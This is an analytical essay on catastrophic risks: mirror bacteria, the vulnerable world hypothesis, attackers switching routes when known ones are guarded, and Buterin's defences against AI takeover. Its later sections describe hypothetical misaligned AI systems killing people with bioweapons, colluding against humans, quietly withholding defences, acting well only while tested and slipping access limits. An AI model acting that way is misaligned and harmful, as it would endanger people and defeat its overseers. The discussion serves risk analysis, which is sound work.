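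Much of the knowledge needed to recognize the danger of mirror bacteria already existed, but it was divided among chemists, immunologists and ecologists. The French chemist Louis Pasteur had proposed a mirror-image biological world in 1860, and researchers had discussed possible dangers for more than 30 years before anyone analysed them thoroughly. Unlike the warnings about asteroids and nuclear winter, this one came before the hazard existed, since the researchers who did the analysis thought that nobody could make mirror bacteria for at least a decade.

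### What the critics answered

Zhu (2025), who studies mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, replied in Nature that creating a mirror organism is "well beyond the reach of present-day science". Scientists did not yet know how to assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He compared an early moratorium to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, and argued that the same reasoning would justify restrictions on distant dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science. Mirror-image molecules are already useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly.

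Zhu also doubts that the immune system would find a whole mirror bacterium as hard to recognize as a single mirror protein. Bacteria contain complex sugars whose handedness varies more in natural life, and these might provoke a stronger immune response. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* gives some support. The anthrax bacterium naturally has an outer coat built from a right-handed amino acid, and a vaccine based on that material has produced antibodies. But the paper says the immune system probably could not mount a response that depends on cutting up proteins, so the remaining defences might not be enough.

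Other critics doubt that a mirror bacterium would thrive outdoors, where much of the food would have the wrong handedness. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modelling that suggests natural cells would outcompete it. A speaker at the US National Academies concluded in slides that the probability of a catastrophe is "likely much lower than has been argued", and that a moratorium should wait for much more research.

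These reasons lower the estimated risk but don't remove it. A bacterium that grows slowly in soil might still kill a person whose immune system ignores it. The warning is also uncertain, and Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. The most direct test would be to make the organism, which is what the warning is meant to prevent. *Microbial Primer* describes one safer test, which is to measure how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients. The mismatch is the same as when mirror-image bacteria grow on ordinary nutrients.

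The two sides partly agree. Zhu supports prohibiting the creation of organisms that could endanger health or the environment, and Adamala and colleagues do not want new restrictions on most research into mirror-image molecules. They disagree mainly about timing. Zhu would use the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell as a checkpoint, because making a mirror version would take much longer and leave time to write rules.

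That checkpoint may be getting closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported an artificial cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, although The Straits Times says it is not alive in the usual sense. The newspaper also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that an AI model more capable than any available at the start of 2026 could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. The checkpoint would not leave enough time if the steps after it became fast.

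### Limits on research in late 2026

The strongest rule so far is in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), the policy that moved away from lists of pathogens. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. According to a footnote, this includes creating mirror organisms.

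The policy has large gaps. It only encourages institutions that receive no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and it states that stopping all such research would take further legislation. It still generally permits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents. The White House is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

No binding worldwide ban on mirror life exists. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary moratorium. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, summarises a March 2026 brief in which another UN body called for a global forum to agree on "red lines". Scientists met in Singapore in September to discuss the rules but did not agree on where to draw such a line. Most of the hard work will already be done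 if the line comes late in the research, but an early line will stop useful medicine. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nobody knows how many other dangers remain unrecognized, as mirror bacteria did until recently. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they greatly improve how the world is governed. By "devastation" he meant an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

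The hypothesis assumes a world much like today's, in which police can't reliably stop every individual or small group, and countries have no reliable way to solve problems together. It also assumes that people have many different motives, and that a few would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. In such a world, a technology that anyone could use to destroy a city would be disastrous, even if nearly everybody wanted to live in peace.

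Bostrom imagined a world in which nuclear bombs were easy to make from common materials. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money. The energy is cheap, so bombs are hard to build mainly because of the materials they need. People did not choose this protection, and nobody in 1930 could have known they would have it.

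Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, easily executed and immensely destructive method that is almost impossible to control. To show how one could go unnoticed, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide normally puts fires out, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so somebody who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. The idea would sound absurd to the inhabitants until they understood the chemistry, at which point any of them could carry it out.

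Those inhabitants would have left fire off their list of dangers, however carefully they made it. Whether the Earth has a similar vulnerability is a fact about nature, which a list of known dangers can't settle. The example doesn't show that such a recipe exists on Earth. Nielsen says nobody knows of one, and he treats the hypothesis as an open question. He contrasts it with a "friendly world", in which people are extremely unlikely to discover a technology that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable. Past survival is only weak evidence for a friendly world, because earlier generations did not have the technologies that future ones will invent.

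Nielsen first thought that the existence of a recipe for ruin depended only on the laws of physics and existing technology. He later decided that it also depends on accidents of history, such as which immune systems happen to have evolved. Mirror bacteria, for example, might be dangerous because life on Earth happens to use molecules of one handedness. If life had evolved with the opposite handedness, bacteria like today's would pose that risk instead.

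In his 2025 essay, Nielsen names mirror bacteria as a possible recipe for ruin, though for now they are neither cheap nor easy to make. He worries that advanced AI could quickly find recipes that people alone would take centuries to discover, or would never discover.

### Whether existing controls would have caught them

These cases added three classes of harm to the list between 1980 and 2024, which suggests that the list was open and may grow again. If new hazards of this importance appeared at random about once every 15 years, the chance of seeing none in the next 15 years would be about 37 per cent. Three hand-picked cases can't establish such a rate, and there were others, such as the 1974 discovery that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. If AI makes research several times faster, the next hazard could come sooner.

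People who want to guard a few inputs can answer that the list of inputs to guard has grown much less than the list of hazards. Nuclear winter would come from nuclear weapons, which need uranium or plutonium, and those were already guarded. Mirror bacteria are a form of engineered biology, and making them would take rare materials, specialised skills and a lot of money. An asteroid impact is mainly a natural hazard, since steering a large asteroid into the Earth would require a major space programme. Producing the potent greenhouse gases that RAND discussed would take large chemical plants.

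This answer is partly right. Once scientists had described the danger of mirror bacteria, governments could extend controls they already had, such as conditions on research funding and rules that screen by function. Adamala and colleagues also suggest monitoring purchases of certain mirror-image molecules, much as DNA suppliers check orders. But the controls that existed in 2019 did not catch the project to build mirror cells, which a government agency funded, because no one had told the people running those controls that it was dangerous. The difficulty of making mirror bacteria kept them from appearing in those years, and would have done so without any controls.

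An existing control that covers a catastrophe may also be aimed at the wrong people. Safeguards on uranium can keep it from a terrorist group, but they don't stop two nuclear-armed governments from starting a war that would cause a nuclear winter.

The best place to stop the development of mirror bacteria may be in the work of legitimate scientists. A physical scientist at RAND argues in Issues in Science and Technology that people who want to cause mass death could not do the long and expensive groundwork alone, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". This argument is persuasive for a small group today, but it would be less so if an AI system could do much of the research for them.

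The most worrying discovery would be one that no control covers, so that DNA suppliers, nuclear inspectors and chip makers would see nothing unusual. It would require only common skills and materials that anyone can buy in shops. A small amount of material would be enough, because the harm would spread by itself or release energy already present in the surroundings, as the fire does on Nielsen's planet. It would also work without a long series of experiments that somebody might notice.

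Before physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, manufacturers used uranium to colour glass and pottery. No government had a reason to guard it as a weapons material, and a complete list of dangerous substances would have omitted it or included it only as a poison. The discovery made this common material dangerous within months. But turning uranium into a bomb still took enormous factories, which governments could control. If anyone could have made a bomb from pottery glaze, governments would have learned of the danger at about the same time as everyone else.

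## Whether guarding the known inputs is enough

A guard at a uranium store can do nothing about a bomb made from pottery glaze, but he can stop people who come for the uranium. How much safer that makes everyone else depends on whether those people then give up, try again or look for another way to get a bomb.

### How the same controls can do a lot or nothing

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the attacker's next move matters. Suppose four known routes to a catastrophe each have a 3 per cent chance of success, and all the unlisted routes together have a 2 per cent chance. Governments then *harden* the known routes, making them more difficult to complete, and cut the chance of success on each to 0.3 per cent.

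If attackers try every route and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97<sup>4</sup> × 0.98, or 13.2 per cent, before hardening. Hardening reduces it to 1 − 0.997<sup>4</sup> × 0.98, or 3.2 per cent, a cut of about three quarters.

But suppose a single attacker makes one attempt and picks the route most likely to work. Before hardening, his best option is a known route with a 3 per cent chance of success. Hardening cuts his chance on the known routes to 0.3 per cent, so he switches to an unlisted one with a 2 per cent chance. The same controls have reduced the risk by only a third. Researchers call this switch *substitution*, or *displacement* when they study ordinary crime.

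The table shows what happens under other assumptions. It treats the unlisted routes as a single route unless it says otherwise.

| What the attacker does | Chance before hardening | Chance after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every route | 13.2% | 3.2% |
| Picks the best route, listed or not | 3% | 2% |
| Picks one of the five routes at random | 2.8% | 0.64% |
| Picks the best route, but knows only the four listed ones | 3% | 0.3% |
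| Picks the best route, with the unlisted risk spread evenly over ten routes | 3% | 0.3% |
| Picks the best route, and plans well enough to make the unlisted one work 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |

Guarding the known routes helps least against an attacker who can find an unlisted route and recognize that it is better than the others. It also matters whether the unlisted risk comes from one good route or many poor ones, because a single attempt can use only one. The last row shows the case that worries people who expect a better planner to find unlisted routes. Guarding the known routes makes no difference there, because the attacker would not have used them anyway.

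Economists who study terrorism often assume that attackers choose among methods. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) reviews models in which a government acts first and terrorists then decide how to attack. It separates defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, which capture or kill terrorists. Arresting a plotter has an advantage over tightening security, because a plotter in prison can't easily switch to another method.

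### What terrorists did after airports installed metal detectors

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, checked whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack. They looked for changes after each new policy in quarterly records of international attacks from 1968 to 1988, allowing for the way each kind of attack rose and fell with the others.

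Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Strengthening embassies similarly reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run. But incidents involving diplomats also fell after metal detectors were introduced, so protecting one target can sometimes reduce attacks on another.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled estimates from five studies of airport security, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures. They found about 6 fewer hijackings in each period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, with no statistically significant change in the total number of attacks. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* goes further, saying Enders found that other complicated attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

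The five studies provide less evidence than their number suggests. Four of them used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely measured the same events, and none covered airport security after 2001. The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to punish or return hijackers, many of whom had been flying to Havana, so metal detectors may not have caused all of the fall in hijackings.

These studies also count attacks rather than deaths. An assassination and the hijacking of a full airliner each count as one attack, although the hijacking endangers far more people. For preventing catastrophes, the number of people endangered matters more than the number of attacks. If controls on pathogens lead a man who wanted to kill thousands to shoot ten people instead, the controls have still prevented a catastrophe. Substitution defeats the controls only if the new method can do about as much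 harm as the old one.

### Why most criminals don't switch

Studies of ordinary crime are more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. It concluded that displacement was the exception, and that when it happened, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

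*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives their counts. The evaluations included 572 checks for displacement, and 26 per cent of the checks showed it. Another 27 per cent showed the opposite, a *diffusion of benefits*, where crime also fell in places or categories that the measure had not targeted. There was no sign of displacement, for example, when banks in New York and Los Angeles improved security at cash machines in the early 1990s. Crime at the machines fell, and robbers did not appear to have moved on to the banks.

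Later reviews reached broadly the same conclusion. The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) covers 65 studies of policing concentrated in the places with the most crime, and finds that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. A European Crime Prevention Network briefing, *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), says that many offenders give up when they lose an easy target.

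But much of the good news is about where crime happens. Nearly half of Guerette and Bowers's checks tested whether crime had moved to another place, and in those, diffusion was more common than displacement, by 37 per cent to 23. The other 300 checks tested for changes in the time, target, method or type of crime, and in those, displacement was more common, by 28 per cent to 17. Only 49 of these tested whether offenders had changed their methods, which is the closest comparison to changing routes, and 11 showed that they had.

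The reasons criminals don't switch also apply poorly to mass killing. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives and how many opportunities are nearby. A casual shoplifter won't cross the city just because his local shop has hired a guard. A career criminal is more likely to look for something else, and a person who has decided to kill thousands of people is more determined than either. He may still be unfamiliar with other methods. Somebody who has spent two years learning microbiology can't easily become a hacker, but an AI adviser could make that switch easier.

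Displacement is also hard to measure. It can go unseen if offenders move to crimes that victims rarely report or police struggle to detect. A plotter who drops one plan and starts another would not appear in any statistics until he acted.

### Buterin's defences against disease

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that instead of guarding the inputs, people could make themselves much harder to kill. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI system called Consensus-1 gains control of the American and Chinese economies. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everybody with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, and sends drones after the survivors.

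Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI system vast new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are today. In the same scenario, people cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if technology advanced that quickly, some of it would go into defence.

Buterin would fight disease by combining better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light with sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected. He also wants equipment that can recognize an unknown virus, and ways to strengthen the immune system in general. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, fast warnings by a factor of 3, and a modest immune boost by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, they would reduce the number of people each patient infects by a factor of 18. Buterin gives a range of 10 to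 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Buterin's claim about measles holds only near the top of his range. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing that number by 18 leaves one or fewer, so outbreaks would stop growing. Dividing it by 10 leaves between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease would still spread. His figures are also rough guesses, offered as an illustration.

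He accepts that a biological war against a powerful AI system would be extremely dangerous even with all these defences. His arguments about disease also don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, though he thinks neither could give an AI system a victory as sudden as the one in the scenario. He aims only to make it probable that an attack would fail in part, which might be enough to deter an AI system that already had a comfortable position.

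### His defences against hacking and persuasion

Clean air and sensors would be little help if an AI system could switch them off or persuade people not to install them. Buterin therefore says that his defences depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the hostile AI system doesn't control them all.
- The system can't hack everybody's defences at once.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

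He thinks the first could go either way, depending on what governments buy over the next few years. He doesn't think the other two are hopeless, though many people do.

Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the long run. If everyone has the best tools for finding flaws, developers can run them before releasing a program and leave nothing for attackers to find. Programmers can also prove mathematically that critical code meets its specification, and isolate it from everything else. Buterin expects ordinary software to stay full of mistakes, because companies would rather add features than remove every flaw. He thinks this is acceptable as long as the systems that keep people alive meet a much higher standard.

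He admits that many security experts are less optimistic. Some of his evidence, a chart of falling error rates in carefully written software, came from an AI research tool's literature survey, so it needs checking. His stronger argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies could not write a secure program, superintelligence would be much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes.

On persuasion, Buterin wants everyone's own device to run an AI system that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. An app in Taiwan already checks suspicious messages for its users. Getting such tools to whole populations would take a long time, so he suggests starting with the politicians, officials and programmers whose decisions matter most.

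### How well AI repairs software

The American defence research agency DARPA tested part of Buterin's argument about software in a contest that ended in August 2025. AI systems had to find and repair flaws in widely used programs without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11 such flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average.

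These are good results for the price, and models have improved greatly since then. But the systems found more flaws than they fixed, and an attacker needs only one remaining flaw. Tests on planted flaws also can't measure how many real flaws were missed.

A patch doesn't help until people install it. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry program spread through computers that still had the flaw and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Waterworks and power stations may take even longer to install patches, because engineers have to test each change and sometimes stop the machinery to make it.

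AI makes this delay more dangerous, since attackers can use the same models to look for flaws. A developer can give defenders a head start by giving them access to a new model first. But if open-weight models follow about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, the repairs have to reach the world's important computers within roughly that time. Buterin may be right about software security in the long run but wrong about the years before then.

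### The replies to Buterin

Kokotajlo (2025) replied to Buterin on LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the discussion there, another researcher, Abram Demski, objected that a superintelligence with harmful goals would probably choose a better method than any plan people could name. This is the unlisted-routes argument again, and Buterin's defences partly answer it because some of them, such as air filters, work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has described. But his essay deals with disease, hacking and persuasion because the AI 2027 scenario did, and an attack that used none of them would avoid most of his defences.

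Demski's other objection is harder to answer. In *AI 2027*, AI systems do nearly all the research, and the best of them work together against people. They would therefore design the filters, vaccines and secure software. If one of those defences threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a bad version.

Kokotajlo thinks a company's AI system could put money into impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it, without anyone noticing. He compares this to OpenAI, which hasn't adopted every reform that an outside expert might suggest for preventing dangerous concentrations of power. People disagree about which reforms matter, so a missing one can't be treated as proof of bad intentions.

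Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 warning about coups, was more hopeful. Staff could ask human experts to list the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI system's. If the system had left out a good idea, the omission would look suspicious, and staff could retrain the system. His co-author Lukas Finnveden thought this could work if the whole company took part. Kokotajlo agreed that this would differ from his scenario, in which the company's leaders trust the system and only a few junior employees are worried.

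They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI system could not overcome even a six-month lead. Davidson replied that building factories and equipment at scale takes years, so defenders six months behind might still have enough time. If he is right, these physical delays protect people even against a much better planner, as long as a trustworthy system is helping them.

Having several competing AI systems wouldn't guarantee that any of them is trustworthy. Finnveden warned that if all of them had harmful goals, they might join forces and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one wouldn't betray the others to humans in return for a reward. Courts and contracts could make people's promises more believable than those of a system planning to break the law. Finnveden replied that people might be unable to judge which system was telling the truth.

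Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He doubted that defences would arrive before the harm, and added that even the Covid-19 pandemic hadn't led governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. The United States banned federal funding for such research in July 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began, which is much slower than Buterin's plan requires.

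### How far Buterin's essay answers them

Buterin's essay addresses part of this. He agrees that defence fails if one system gets far ahead of all the others, and concludes that people should try to prevent this. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the worst case as a sudden discovery that lets its owner find every other improvement before anyone else can. He therefore opposes the common idea that a well-meaning country or company should win the race and protect everybody. If the winner's AI system had harmful goals, nobody else would be strong enough to resist it.

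He recommends slowing down the most advanced AI, preferably through a treaty on the hardware it needs, and spreading AI abilities widely enough that others can keep up. This counters the claim that the best systems would all be on one side, but only if governments follow his advice. It doesn't address Finnveden's worry that every system might share the same faults. Demski thought this likely even with thousands of companies, because they would train their systems on similar data with similar methods.

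The dispute narrowed as it went on. Kokotajlo agreed that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in his scenario, that more time would help defenders, and that relying on one dominant AI system was dangerous. But he distinguished preventing a quick victory from winning a war. He argued that an unhackable power grid would not be enough for France if it then faced a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

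He also thought it sometimes makes more sense to stop attackers than to protect every target. For example, police catch murderers because it isn't possible to put the whole population in body armour. In his view, the most powerful AI systems at any time have to be trustworthy, whatever else people do. He has since co-written *AI 2040*, a set of recommendations for delaying superintelligence.

### Defences that don't need a list

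Several defences, including clean air, work without anyone knowing the attack plan, so they can also reduce the chance of success on unlisted routes. In the calculation with four known routes, an attacker who chooses the route has a 3 per cent chance of success. A defence that halved the chance on every route would cut this to 1.5 per cent, while hardening the known routes tenfold cut it only to 2 per cent.

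| Defence | What it covers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Many airborne diseases, natural or engineered | Diseases that spread by food, water or touch; infections outdoors |
| Stored food | Any cause of failed harvests or broken supply lines | Disasters that outlast the stores; theft or unfair distribution |
| Backup systems | Hacking, accidents, storms and equipment failures | Attacks that reach the backups or destroy equipment nobody can replace |
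| Early detection | Harm that grows or spreads before it becomes severe | Harm that is sudden, or that nobody can stop once they find it |
| Limits on an AI system's access | Any plan that needs access the system doesn't have | People who need only advice; systems that escape their limits |
| Work on an AI system's aims | Every route that such a system might choose for itself | People who misuse it; systems that only appear to have good aims |

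Stored food would help in a nuclear winter, after a volcanic eruption or if a new organism attacked crops. The world's grain stocks equal roughly 30 per cent of what people and animals use in a year, and about half of them are in China. That would cover one bad harvest but not several years of failed ones. Larger stores would cost money every year and might never be needed.

Backups have to be separate from the systems they replace. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through the computers of the shipping company Maersk. It wiped nearly every copy of the directory Maersk needed to rebuild its network, because the copies were connected to one another. One survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline. An attacker who plans ahead would look for the backups first, so the safest ones are those the attacker can't reach, such as paper instructions and hand-operated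 valves.

Early detection requires either testing for the right threat or using a method that can find threats nobody thought to test for. In June 2022 polio paralysed a man in New York State. Laboratories had been collecting sewage to monitor Covid-19 but had not tested it for polio. When they did, they found poliovirus in samples taken weeks before he fell ill. The equipment Buterin wants reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it could find a virus no one had thought of, but somebody would still have to recognize it as dangerous.

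If infections double every three days, an outbreak grows from a thousand people to a million in about 30 days. Raising the alarm at a thousand infections instead of a million therefore gives governments an extra month to isolate patients and warn everyone else. They would lose most of that month if officials spent three weeks deciding whether the alarm was real.

Limits on access are the most direct protection against an AI system acting alone. A system that can't send messages outside a company can't order materials or hire helpers, whatever it has planned. But these limits depend on software and on staff configuring it correctly. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to isolate them. Companies also have a reason to relax the limits, since a system that can read email, write programs and make payments is more useful to them than one that can't.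 The approval steps in banks and armies add some protection when an AI system has more access than it should.

Work on an AI system's aims, called *alignment*, could protect against the most routes to catastrophe. A system that didn't aim to harm people or take power would have no reason to look for an unlisted route, so defenders wouldn't need to be cleverer than it. Alignment is also the only defence in the table that could get stronger as the system became more capable, because a trustworthy system would help build the other defences.

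It is hard to know whether alignment has worked. A system with harmful aims could behave well if it realized that people were testing it. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, commented under Kokotajlo's post that learning to judge a system's aims may matter more than learning to build a system with good ones. Until people can judge a system's aims, alignment can't replace the other defences, which at least don't depend on the system's honesty.

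### Whom hardening stops

Hardening known routes works best against people with limited skill. They know few routes, find it hard to learn new ones and can't easily tell which would work. The police may also catch them after one failed attempt. They are close to the attacker in the calculation who knows only the listed routes, whose chance of success fell from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy group, gave up the idea of buying dangerous bacteria from a legitimate collection.

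AI advice could weaken this protection by teaching people about other routes. Many of those routes would still need scarce materials, so controls on materials become more important as knowledge gets easier to obtain.

Governments are harder to stop. They can make their own materials, train their own specialists and try again after a failure, and most of the controls depend on their cooperation. Hardening can delay a state or make its preparations easier to notice, but preventing it from acting depends mostly on diplomacy and deterrence.

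Guarding the known inputs mainly delays an AI system that plans much better than its defenders. Suppose the system makes one attempt each year, using the best route it can find. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, it would succeed after 33 years on average. At 2 per cent, it would take 50. The extra 17 years would be very valuable to people working on alignment or stockpiling food. But the chance would rise if the system kept improving, and the system might not need to attack every year.

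Buterin's hope of deterring such a system has the same problem, because a deterred system can wait. If companies and governments are giving it more access and authority each year, an attack that would fail today may succeed later, or the system may gain control without having to attack anyone.
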